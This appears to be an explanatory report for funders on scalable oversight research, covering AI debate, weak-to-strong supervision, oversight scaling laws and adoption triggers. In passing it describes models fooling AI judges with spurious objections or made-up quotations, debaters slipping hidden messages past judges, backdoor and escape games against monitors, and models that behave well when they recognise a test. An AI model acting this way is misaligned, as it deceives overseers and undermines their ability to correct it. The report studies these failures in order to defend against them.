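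With debate, the model didn't develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This matters more than the two extra correct answers per hundred, because a developer without an answer key won't know when to stop training.

The critic did learn some bad habits. It complained about ambiguous wording in the problems, and it made up quotations when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. With the weakened judge, letting the first model write a rebuttal kept both the judge's verdicts and that model's accuracy more stable. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made no difference, but they tested models that weren't being trained against the judge. Parts of a protocol may therefore help more during training than tests without training suggest.

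Training can also make debate look worse. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. It isn't clear why the results diverged, because the two experiments differed in several ways, including that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve before training.

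### How success falls as the gap grows

A test at one gap doesn't show what will happen at a wider one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of many ability levels play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer:

- In Mafia, villagers try to work out from conversation which player is secretly eliminating them.
- In debate, a judge chooses between two debaters.
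- In the backdoor game, one model hides a malicious flaw in a program and another inspects the code.
- In the wargame, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

They rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess. If the overseen model's skill at a game is d points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

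An overseer wins half its games against an equal opponent and about 9% when it is 400 points behind. The researchers measured general ability separately, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then estimated how much each point of general ability adds to a model's skill in each role.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that when a model is 400 Elo points above its overseer in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the wargame. Debate leads mostly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Success generally falls further as the gap grows, though debate levels off at about 50%.

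The estimates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, which assume that the trends continue in a straight line. The models in the study had ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart.

The trends give some reason for hope. In debate and the wargame, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents did hardly any better. In the backdoor game, stronger attackers won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Those working backdoors were no harder to spot than the ones weaker models wrote. All these models are now old, and the results might differ for a model that could hide its work better.

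### Overseeing in several steps

A developer can bridge a wide capability gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The success figures above are already based on the best number of steps for each game. Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance, since every step has to succeed.

Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of ability adds one point of skill in either role. Suppose also that the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, so that an overseer beats a model of equal ability 91% of the time.

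| Steps | Gap per step | Success per step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Four steps more than triple the chance of success, but oversight still fails two times in three. Eight steps do worse than four because there are more chances to fail and no step can succeed more than 91% of the time, however small the gap. Splitting the gap into steps doesn't help if the overseer has no advantage over an equally capable system. In that case, one 800-point step succeeds 1.0% of the time, and two 400-point steps both succeed 0.8% of the time.

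Burns and colleagues tested a series of small steps, in which each model labeled data for the next larger one. This clearly helped on chess puzzles, where a single large step had worked badly, but it helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on ChatGPT preferences. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a method that works across a small gap will also work across a large one divided into small steps.

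### Success over several generations

Each new generation of models is a step, so even a developer that never plans to cross a wide gap will face many of them. The table shows the chance that oversight succeeds in every generation, assuming the chance of success is the same each time and failures are independent.

| Success per generation | After 3 generations | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
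|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |

A method that works 90% of the time in each generation will probably fail at least once in seven generations. To have a 90% chance of getting through ten generations, a developer needs a method that works about 99% of the time in each.

The real chance that the method works on all ten generations could be higher. If a method works either on every generation or on none, a 90% chance of success on the first is also a 90% chance for all ten. A developer might also notice a failure and retrain the model before it oversees the next one. But the chance could be lower if small errors carry over and make each new overseer a little worse, or if the gap between generations widens.

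None of the accuracy figures in this section can go directly into the table, because researchers don't yet know how to convert accuracy per question into the safety of each generation of models. A judge who gets 76% of questions right doesn't imply a 24% chance of a badly trained model, since training uses many judgements and some errors cancel out. Burns and colleagues' strong models were better than the supervisors that trained them. But a small error that always favours the same trick can ruin training, as the impersonation example shows.

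Showing success rates this high would also take much larger experiments. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each dataset in their debate game. A method that succeeded 20 times out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. At that failure rate, its chance of getting through ten generations would be only 22%. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes about 300 independent trials without a failure.

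### How to read a positive result

A funder can learn most of what matters about a positive result by asking how the overseer was weaker than the AI, whether the AI was trained against that overseer, and whether the AI was trying to mislead it.

| Experiment | Overseer's weakness | Training against the overseer | Attempt to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Less knowledge or time | No | No |
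| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | Less capable model | Learned from its labels | No |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | No access to the text | No, but kept the most persuasive arguments | One debater had to defend a wrong answer |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | No access to the text, or a less capable model | No | One debater had to defend a wrong answer |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | Less capable model | No | Yes, on instruction |
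| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | Less capable model | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Less capable model | Yes | On instruction, in some runs |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026 | People without expertise | No | One debater had to defend a wrong answer |

The gap between the stand-in overseer and the AI should resemble the one the developer expects. A result from a test that hides a text from the overseer is relevant to an auditor who can't read a million lines of logs but would recognise the incriminating one, and much less relevant to a mathematician who can't follow a proof. The size of the gap also matters. The best evidence comes from testing a method at several sizes, which shows whether its benefit grows or shrinks as the gap widens.

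Testing a judge without training a model against it is mainly useful for deciding what to train. Such a test can show that the judge has enough information to reach the right verdict, but not that it will still reach that verdict once a model has learned its weaknesses.

The evidence is weakest on AIs that try to mislead people, because in nearly all these experiments the AI did so only when told to. In some of their 2026 runs, Kenton and colleagues told the model to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem was the easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to mislead for its own reasons might be much harder to correct, and might behave well whenever it recognised an experiment.

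Negative results need similar care. *debate with self play best of n optimization* argues that if debate training doesn't help on tasks with checkable answers, it almost certainly won't help on fuzzy ones. That is a sensible reason to start with maths and code. But Elasky and colleagues found no benefit for two pairs of models and large benefits for three pairs of more capable models, so a protocol that fails today may only need a better critic. A funder should know why a protocol failed before dropping it.

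None of the experiments in the table had people judge a model trained to win their approval in debate. Training a model directly on human verdicts would be very expensive, because it needs far more verdicts than people can give. A cheaper version would train the debaters against an AI judge, save copies of them at several points, and have people judge debates between the copies. If people's accuracy fell from the early copies to the late ones, the debaters would have learned tricks that work on people as well as on the AI judge. The 2024 experiment on ordinary human feedback compared people's verdicts before and after training with 45 participants, so a small research group should easily be able to run a similar test of debate.

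## Checking what could make a method fail above human level

A method can pass every stand-in test and still fail on a stronger model, because some problems only matter once the AI is better than the people judging it. Researchers already know of several such problems, some from small versions seen in experiments and others only from mathematical results so far.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate depends on the honest debater showing the judge where the other side went wrong. Obfuscated arguments prevent this, because neither debater knows where the flaw is. Irving told 80,000 Hours that in Beth Barnes's physics debates at OpenAI, the honest debater could say only that the argument was mush. The dishonest debater would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

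A judge can't solve this by distrusting complicated arguments, because on hard questions the honest debater will often need one too.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes that neither debater can find. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. An opponent who can challenge only one range has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the right one. Repeatedly halving the list doesn't help, because the opponent then has to guess the correct half ten times in a row, which also happens about 1 time in 1,000.

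The honest debater can still know that the number isn't prime by using a quick test that doesn't involve finding the factors, and it could explain that test to the judge. But a debater that reached its answer by intuition has no such explanation to give. Irving thinks people and AI models answer many questions this way, guessing first and producing the reasoning afterwards. He expects that amplification and other oversight methods could also run into obfuscated arguments once people can't supervise reliably, though he isn't certain.

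Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues designed their 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and a second AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true. The prover can challenge any estimate as too high or too low, and the estimator does well if the prover can't tell which estimates are wrong.

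In the number example, the estimator could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are right on average, since 999 of the 1,000 claims are true, and the prover can't show which estimate is too high without finding the factor. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The judge therefore no longer accepts that the number is prime, even though nobody has found the false claim.

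But if the number really were prime, a dishonest estimator could give the same 99.9% and lower the estimated probability of a true conclusion to 37%, using errors too small to catch reliably. The protocol's guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates barely change the conclusion. For example, suppose a conclusion holds if at least five of nine independent pieces of evidence are right. If the chance that each is right falls from 90% to 89%, the conclusion's chance of holding falls only from 99.91% to 99.86%.

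In online comments, Irving adds that the prover has to know how to answer the claims correctly, and that the two debaters need similar abilities, as two copies of one model would. A much stronger prover could find arguments that the estimator can't defend against. The protocol therefore suits conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence, but not long deductions in which every step has to be right, although formal proof can handle many of those in mathematics. It isn't clear which kind of argument developers will need to show that a model is safe. A year after the protocol came out, Irving still said the problem had no good solution.

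Few experiments since Barnes's could have shown how common obfuscated arguments are. Irving says the later ones lacked the statistical power to detect them, so a good result in a debate experiment is weak evidence that they won't appear. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate. It lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as a separate requirement, along with good human input and assurance that training explores enough possible behaviours.

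### Training against a judge who doesn't improve

Irving's example of the Go program that learns only how to beat one weak opponent applies to people too. Irving, a strong amateur, says that after too many games against weak players he has to resist playing moves that a good player would punish. When a model trains on human ratings, the rater is in the position of the weak opponent, so the model can learn to give answers that a better judge would mark down.

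A small test before training can easily miss a trick that fools the judge. Suppose the trick turns up in one answer in 10,000. A test on 200 answers has a 98% chance of missing it. But if training produces 100,000 answers, the trick will appear about ten times, and the judge will reward it each time, so training will make it more common.

The best Go programs avoid bad habits by playing against themselves, so their opponent improves along with them. Debate borrows this idea, but it only partly carries over, because a judge who isn't improving decides the winner, whereas in Go the rules do. An opponent that spots a trick still has to explain it in a way the judge can follow. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training test, the opponent did protect an AI judge from tricks that had fooled it without debate, so this limitation is a reason to limit and monitor training rather than give up on debate.

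For now, developers can also compare the training judge's verdicts with those of a much stronger judge, such as a panel of experts who spend several days on each answer. If the verdicts differ more often as training goes on, the developer should stop training. This check will no longer work on any task where the model becomes better than the whole panel.

### Models unlike any that researchers have tested

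Irving says that models' accuracy starts to decay after a couple of turns of back-and-forth argument, so current experiments test only very short debates. People can debate for hours and make dozens or even hundreds of points, and a superintelligent model presumably could too. Longer debates might help the judge more, because the honest side would have time to answer every evasion, but they would also give a dishonest debater more room to build an argument whose flaw nobody can find. The finding that rebuttals add little for today's models doesn't show which effect will be larger.

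Researchers can respond by repeating the experiments on every new model. If accuracy holds up for two turns with one model, five with the next and fifteen with the one after, they can anticipate long debates and test them before much depends on them. Leike hopes for roughly this in *Alignment is not solved*, where he expects many small improvements to lead to an automated alignment researcher, with safeguards changing alongside the models.

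This checking would work less well if models improved in large jumps. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, one participant argues that progress has been extremely smooth, so developers can learn from each failure before the next model arrives. Another replies that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between successive models keeps growing. A third points out that this depends on the units, because an exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They suggest measuring how often people prefer a new model's answer to the old one's, and their impression is that such ratings have risen roughly linearly over time.

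If that's right, a model that oversees its immediate successor faces about the same difficulty each time. But people's ratings don't rise. Suppose each generation gains 100 Elo points, the chess-style rating used in the oversight games, and a person starts level with the current model. After five generations, the person is 500 points behind, and their chance of winning a game that depends only on ability has fallen from 50% to 5%.

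Go also suggests that AI may stay near human level only briefly. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues note in *The Problem* (2025) that within a year, Go programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. General-purpose models have progressed more slowly, but if they passed through the human range that quickly, researchers would have about a year to test methods on models that are strong enough for the results to be informative but whose outputs experts can still check.

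Some failures may not appear until the model is dangerous. Current models sometimes cheat in small ways, and Irving sees no strong reason to expect such a model to behave well once it could succeed at something far worse. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that nobody can verify a scheme for giving AI humane values by testing it on AIs too weak to kill us if the scheme fails. This argument is hard to answer for a model that deliberately hides its intentions, but it is much weaker for problems such as declining accuracy in long debates, which a model would have no reason to hide.

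### True arguments that steer the judge

Most theoretical work on debate is about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a right verdict isn't enough, because a debater can usually win with many different true arguments and can choose among them for its own reasons. Suppose a debater is correctly arguing that a program is safe. It could pick the arguments that also make the judge trust everything else by the same programmer. The verdict would be right, but the judge might then check the programmer's next program less carefully.

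Holland and colleagues study this in an earlier debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater reports the probability of each step in a long calculation, and the other can object to a report. The judge then settles the dispute by sampling the step many times, which for some steps means asking for human judgements. Because samples are noisy, the judge has to tolerate small errors:

tolerated error = 1 ÷ (4d), where d is about 150K

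samples per dispute = 192 × d² × log 100

K measures how sensitive the final answer is to errors in the steps. If K is 1, the tolerated error is 1/600. A debater can therefore shift its reports by slightly less than that, in whichever direction conveys its hidden message, and still expect to win. The information this reveals grows with the square of the shift and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the whole message has been revealed. A debater that reveals very little in ten rounds could reveal a hundred times as much in a thousand.

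Tightening the tolerance takes many more samples. With K at 1, the formula requires 20 to 30 million for a single dispute. Those numbers come from a proof, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer, but halving the tolerated error would still require four times as many. Holland and colleagues propose a less demanding partial fix in which the opponent also looks for leanings that persist across several rounds. This leaves less room for a steady slant, but it gives the judge some extra work and doesn't stop every way of slipping in a message.

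The result applies to a mathematical model of debate, so it doesn't show how strongly a real debater could influence a real judge. The harm is probably smaller if the judge is an AI that starts each debate with no memory of earlier ones. People remember earlier debates, so developers should be more careful about letting one person judge a long series of them.

### Wrong verdicts that multiply

Much of the theory also assumes that the debaters already know what will convince the judge. In practice, they have to learn it from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses this learning problem. In each round, the debaters propose an answer, argue about it and find out whether that particular debate convinced the judge, but they never see the correct answer.

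They prove that in some cases opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose their arguments to find out what the judge accepts, instead of trying to beat each other. This is awkward for debate because competition is supposed to keep the debaters honest, and two models that cooperate could also mislead the judge together.

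Wrong verdicts are more worrying. Suppose the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but the actual judge gives k wrong verdicts. Lechner and colleagues show that in some cases mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. In ordinary learning, where the learner sees mostly correct answers, a comparable limit is roughly k + √(kd) + d. If d is 10 and k is 100, these formulas give about 1,000 mistakes for debate and 140 for ordinary learning, ignoring constant factors.

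Lechner and colleagues constructed these cases to prove that the problem can occur, and typical cases may be much better. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, found that strong models often became more accurate than the weak models that labelled their training data. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a judge who is wrong 2% of the time will produce a model with the same error rate.

Errors that all point the same way are worse than random ones. In the comments mentioned earlier, Irving describes debate as a shortcut to the verdict people would reach if they worked through every branch of an argument. If people are biased, working through every branch would lead to the wrong verdict, and a perfect shortcut would only reach it sooner. His example is safety research, where AI companies plan to use scalable oversight and people love to be optimistic that a new scheme might work. Giving reviewers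 deliberately flawed research would also measure this bias.

### Hard fuzzy tasks

Anthropic's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 is probably the most direct evidence that the methods might not work where developers will need them most. Leike's guess is that the labelled tasks don't benefit from reasoning. If he is right, debate, amplification and AI-written critiques can't help with those tasks, because they all try to improve a judgement by adding reasoning. For example, if thinking longer doesn't help a person choose the better of two poems, a debate about the poems probably won't either.

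Poor labels could produce the same result. Suppose each task has two options and the labels are right 70% of the time. A method that raises true accuracy from 80% to 90% would appear to raise it only from 62% to 66%, because its correct answers would be marked wrong whenever the label was wrong. Detecting a 4-point gain takes about six times as many examples as detecting a 10-point gain, so a small experiment could easily miss a useful method.

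These explanations imply different funding decisions. If labels are the problem, the methods may already work and the money should go into better labels. A few experts could spend a day on each example, or researchers could use questions whose answers will be known later, such as which of two research projects will succeed. If the methods still made no difference with good labels, that would be a reason to spend less on them, at least for that kind of task.

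Leike also says that judgements of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time, so AI could speed up most of the work without being good at them. But an hour spent choosing a project can determine how a team spends the next six months, so these judgements may matter much more than their share of the time would imply.

Irving suspects that companies have for some time been training models on fuzzy tasks (those without clear answers) by asking a model to judge the results. He thinks this works for a while and eventually breaks down. He would like to see public measurements of how well models do on fuzzy tasks but hasn't found any. Such measurements would help funders tell whether progress on these tasks is stalling or merely lagging behind progress on maths and code.

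### Assistants whose trustworthiness nobody has shown

Most oversight protocols use an AI to help judge another AI, so a dishonest assistant could make them fail. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* compares these protocols to a proof by induction without a base case, because nobody has yet built the first safe assistant.

The post suggests using unaided people and AI-assisted people as separate filters, and releasing a system only if both groups judge it safe. Suppose unaided people miss half of all dangerous systems and assisted people miss 20%. If their errors are independent, 10% of dangerous systems will get past both groups. But if every system that fools the assisted people also fools the unaided ones, 20% will get past both, the same as with assisted people alone. Unaided people will also become less useful as a filter when the work gets too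 hard for them to follow.

Irving describes the problem as one of timing. If developers already had a perfectly aligned superintelligence, it could supervise its own training from the beginning, possibly with today's algorithms. Instead, they have to use weaker, imperfect models to guide stronger ones. This process could settle into good behaviour if each generation corrects some of the faults it inherits, but not if each generation makes them worse.

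In a simple model, the first assistant misjudges 10% of cases and each generation multiplies the error rate by a factor r. After five generations, the error rate falls to 3.3% if r is 0.8 but rises to 25% if r is 1.2. Researchers could estimate r now by training an assistant with a known flaw, letting it help train the next model, and measuring how much of the flaw survives.

The best way to deal with the missing first case is to design protocols that don't need a trustworthy assistant. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, favours testing protocols on the assumption that the AI is trying to subvert them. One team designs the protocol, and another tries to get bad work past it. A protocol that survives a strong attack doesn't depend on the assistant's good intentions. But people and today's models may not be able to attack it as cleverly as a superhuman model could.

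### How far the methods might reach

Greenblatt thinks scalable oversight is a good research direction but doubts that methods such as debate and amplification will work on arbitrarily powerful models. He would aim them at AIs that are about as capable as people or somewhat more capable, and possibly far better in a few narrow areas. Paul Christiano similarly thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to Patel's summary of their interview.

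A method with limited reach would be enough for Leike's plan, which needs people to oversee only a human-level AI researcher. A developer without such a plan would get much less from it, especially if models passed through its range in a few months.

Irving wants methods that still work on superintelligence, and thinks researchers can use theory to study them before it exists. They can write down a mathematical model of an AI with superhuman intuitions and try to prove that a protocol works on it. They can't yet produce such a proof even in a simplified setting. Irving argues that the leading companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them, and that experiments might miss effects that appear only above human level.

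So far, theory has a slightly better record as a way to understand obstacles than as a way to discover them. Barnes found obfuscated arguments by watching people debate, and the mathematical account came afterwards. But Lechner and colleagues used mathematics to find a problem with learning from imperfect judges, one that the debate experiments hadn't revealed. They also show how a proof can address the wrong question. The original argument for debate assumed an AI that could solve extremely hard computational problems, but they think a superhuman AI's advantage is more likely to come from having learned things about the world that people haven't.

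Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, is much more pessimistic. He and Irving debated scalable oversight at a research conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superintelligence is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response to prevent it.

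Irving and Yudkowsky disagree less about today's methods than this suggests. Irving also says none of them definitely works at scale, and wants AI development to slow down now. They differ mainly on whether people could fix the methods if they tried, and Yudkowsky doubts the institutions as well as the technical ideas. A new proof about debate would therefore do little to settle the dispute. If a developer found a serious flaw in its oversight and delayed a valuable model until the flaw was fixed, that would be better evidence against Yudkowsky's view of institutions.

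### What researchers can study now

Researchers can study part of every obstacle with current models and people. The part they can't study now is mostly how well a superhuman model could exploit each weakness.

| Obstacle | Possible study now | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated arguments | Give human judges tasks that invite hidden flaws; check whether real safety arguments are stable | How often superhuman models produce such arguments |
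| A judge who doesn't improve | Train against a weak judge and check with a strong one | Tasks on which no stronger judge exists |
| Decay in long debates | Count how many turns each new model can sustain | Debates with hundreds of points between superhuman models |
| True arguments that steer the judge | Measure how a debate changes the judge's later decisions | How much influence a superhuman debater has |
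| Wrong verdicts | Add known errors to the verdicts and measure the trained model's mistakes | Which mistakes people make about superhuman work |
| Hard fuzzy tasks | Repeat earlier tests with much better labels | Tasks that neither experts nor later events can settle |
| Untrustworthy assistants | Follow a planted flaw through several generations | A hidden goal that the model conceals from every test |

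A funder should give most weight to studies whose results could change which method to build. Studies of obfuscated arguments are a good example. If most real safety arguments turn out to be unstable, prover-estimator debate won't cover them, and researchers should look for another protocol while they still have time. Measuring a superhuman debater's influence can wait, because nobody can do it yet and the safe course for now is to assume it could be large.

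The study of wrong verdicts would be one of the easiest to start. Researchers could train a model with debate on maths problems that have known answers, as Google DeepMind did, and reverse 1%, 2% or 5% of the judge's verdicts. If the trained model's error rate rose only slightly, the worst cases in the theory would probably matter little for that kind of training. If it rose several times as fast as the share of reversed verdicts, developers would know they need much more accurate judges before they rely on debate. Researchers should also try reversing the same number of verdicts so that they all favour one particular mistake, since human errors are unlikely to be random.

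## Keeping a method ready and getting it used

An oversight protocol that works in 2026 may be useless by 2029 if nobody maintains it. The lead time left when the warning comes depends on how far researchers got with the method and whether anyone has kept it working since.

### Four levels of readiness

The table sorts methods into four levels. "Production" means the training and testing of models that a developer will release.

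| Level | Example | Still to do | What decays | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published idea | Prover-estimator debate | Write the code, choose tasks, test it with real judges | Its assumptions about models may turn out wrong | Almost none |
| Working small-scale code | Debate as a way to label a stronger model's answers | Train a model against the judge | Instructions tuned to particular models; test questions that newer models have already seen | A retest on each new model |
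| Tested in a realistic training run | Google DeepMind's debate training on maths problems | Try harder tasks, check the results with people, integrate it | Settings such as the learning rate and word limit; knowledge of which tricks fool the judge | A new training run every generation or two |
| Running on some production tasks | AI-written critiques, which OpenAI began adding to its rating process in 2024 | Extend it to tasks that raters can't judge | The benefit of AI help, as raters and models change | Continuous checks on accuracy |

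A developer starting from the published idea would need about nine years at debate's past pace. One starting from a finished design and small-scale code would need about three years, and one starting after a realistic training test would need about one.

Outside researchers can rarely get a method into production on their own. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his organisation, Resolution, hopes to show companies which algorithms do and don't overcome a known obstacle. The companies would then have to reproduce the result on their own systems. He doesn't expect Resolution's versions to be perfectly tuned, because outsiders can't see much of how a company trains its models. A funder who wants a method in production therefore needs a company to commit staff and computing time, and should ask for that commitment before paying for the last stages of outside work.

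### What upkeep involves

Written ideas stay useful for longer than anything fitted to a particular model. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan at the research organisation Transluce to train an AI to answer questions about another AI, such as when the other AI hides its abilities. This assistant would learn from a very large number of experiments on one model, so much of what it learned would presumably go out of date when the developer replaced that model.

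The experiments would still be useful. Each is a short program that changes something about the model, for example by telling it that it is being tested, and measures the effect. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand. A developer could run the same programs on the next model and train a new assistant on the results. The same approach makes sense for debate. A developer should keep the code, the test questions and a record of failed settings, and expect to retrain the debaters.

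Keeping small-scale code working might cost roughly $290,000 a year for a developer that releases three models a year and retests the method on each. Each retest would need $20,000 of computing, about what Anthropic spent on its nine AI researchers, and $10,000 for 500 human judgements at $20 each. Half of one researcher's time would cost another $200,000 a year, more than two-thirds of the total. AI may soon take over much of the retuning, but somebody still has to notice when a result looks wrong.

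Keeping a method tested in realistic training would cost much more, because each retest means training a large model. A developer could save money by running the full test on every second generation of models and the small test on the rest. The saving wouldn't be worthwhile if the small test couldn't detect failures caused by training. A test of Google DeepMind's AI judge before training, for example, couldn't have detected such failures.

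People's response to AI help can change even when the model doesn't. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that as raters gained practice at checking facts, even the best form of AI help stopped improving their accuracy, and the forms that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate. A developer that tested its raters only in their first week would have overestimated the lasting benefit of the help.

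### What developers already use

Developers are using or testing the simpler methods from scalable oversight research. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, an AI rater checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers to users' prompts. It searched the web for evidence on each sentence and gave a verdict, repeating this 50 times per sentence. The share of runs that agreed served as a measure of its confidence.

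The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, against 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the evidence the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, raised it further to 91.3%.

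This is a realistic test on a company's own product, though the raters were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. The test doesn't show that Google trains Gemini on ratings made this way.

OpenAI's code critic is the clearest case of a company starting to adopt a method. The critic did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues point out that people working with it did no better than the critic alone. If adding a person doesn't improve the verdict, a company has an obvious reason to let the AI judge by itself.

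That may be roughly what happened next. Irving suspects that companies train on AI judges' verdicts, and thinks the practice goes back to OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024 that reasons at length before answering. He hasn't worked at one of these companies during that time and says he doesn't know for certain. Anthropic was using AI judgements in training even earlier, in its 2022 Constitutional AI method, which has a model judge answers against written principles. Jain and colleagues count the method as this kind of oversight.

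Scalable oversight is probably also part of the leading companies' plans for much stronger models. Irving's rough guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind intend to keep such models safe by combining training for good character, models that help supervise themselves as they get stronger, and close monitoring. He thinks this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

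The claim that the research is unadopted is therefore wrong about AI-assisted rating and AI judges. It still seems right about debate and amplification, which have been tested in experiments but, as far as outsiders can tell, are not used in production. This matters because Google DeepMind's model learned to fool an AI judge working alone, and debate prevented this. If Irving is right about current training, companies have adopted AI judges, the easier part of scalable oversight, without the debate that keeps models from fooling them. Research on debate would then be more useful to companies now than the insurance argument implies.

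### Using a method before it is essential

A developer could start using debate on some production tasks while people can still check the results. Most importantly, production work exposes faults that a short experiment misses. For example, a team can discover without any theory that critics win by writing longer and longer answers, but only if it runs the training and examines the results. Early use also keeps the team in practice and shows what resources the method requires. When raters begin to fail, the developer can extend a system that already runs, which is much easier than setting one up for the first time.

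The best argument against early use is that success on easy tasks can make a developer too confident about hard ones. Bridgers described in 2024 how this can happen when AI helps raters. Their overall accuracy improves, but a separate look at the cases where the AI was wrong shows that its help made them less accurate there.

Suppose unaided raters are right on 75% of the cases the AI gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. AI help raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to 30%.

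| Share of cases the AI gets right | Raters alone | Raters with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy tasks) | 73.5% | 84% |
| 60% (hard tasks) | 69% | 66% |

The raters trust the AI equally on easy and hard tasks. Its help raises their accuracy by 10.5 points on easy tasks but lowers it by 3 points on hard ones, and it stops being useful once the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time. A developer that tested only the easy tasks would be pleased with the method and extend it to tasks where it makes raters less accurate.

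Jain and colleagues found evidence that the form of help that worked best across all their sentences wasn't the best on those where the AI was unsure. A developer that chose a design by its average result would have picked the wrong one for the cases it planned to send to people.

This is a reason to measure early use carefully rather than avoid it. A developer can plant errors in the AI's help and report raters' accuracy on those cases separately. It can also have people do a random 5% of ratings without help, to check whether the help still improves on what they do alone. Without these checks, early use may be worse than leaving the method unused, because a developer that knows its method is untested will at least be cautious with it.

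### Setting a trigger

A developer that decides to wait needs a trigger, a rule set in advance for when it will start switching to the new method. Otherwise each team can reasonably decide that the next release is too important to disrupt, and the company may never switch. A usable trigger needs a measured rater error rate, a named person who has to act on it, and a date by which a trial run must start.

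One suitable measure is the gap between raters' approval of right and wrong outputs. The developer shouldn't wait until the gap is too small for ratings to be useful, because switching takes time:

trigger gap = lowest acceptable gap + (fall per release × releases before the method is running)

Suppose the lowest acceptable gap is 20 points, the gap falls by 15 points per release, and a new model comes out every four months.

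| Readiness of the method | Time to get it running | Trigger gap |
|---|---|---|
| Already running on some production tasks | 4 months | 35 points |
| Tested in a realistic training run | 1 year | 65 points |
| Working small-scale code | 3 years | 155 points |

The gap can't exceed 100 points, so at the last figure no trigger would give enough notice. A developer that has only small-scale code has to keep working on it now, whatever its raters' current scores. Better preparation lets the developer wait longer before switching.

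The test also has to be large enough to detect a small drop. With 200 right outputs and 200 wrong ones, a measured gap of 70 points could easily be off by 7 in either direction, so the developer couldn't tell whether the true gap had fallen to 65. With 1,000 of each, the likely error is about 3 points.

A complete trigger might read: "If raters' gap on security-related code falls below 65 points, the head of model training will start a trial of debate within 30 days and report the result before the next release." The person named needs the authority to take computing time from other projects and delay a release. The company should also decide beforehand what result would lead it to adopt the method, since people who are behind schedule may otherwise find reasons to call a good result inconclusive.

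Hard fuzzy tasks have no answer key, so the trigger for trying an oversight method on them has to be a date or an event that anyone can verify. A developer could commit to a trial by June 2027 or before it lets AI do most of its alignment research, whichever comes first.

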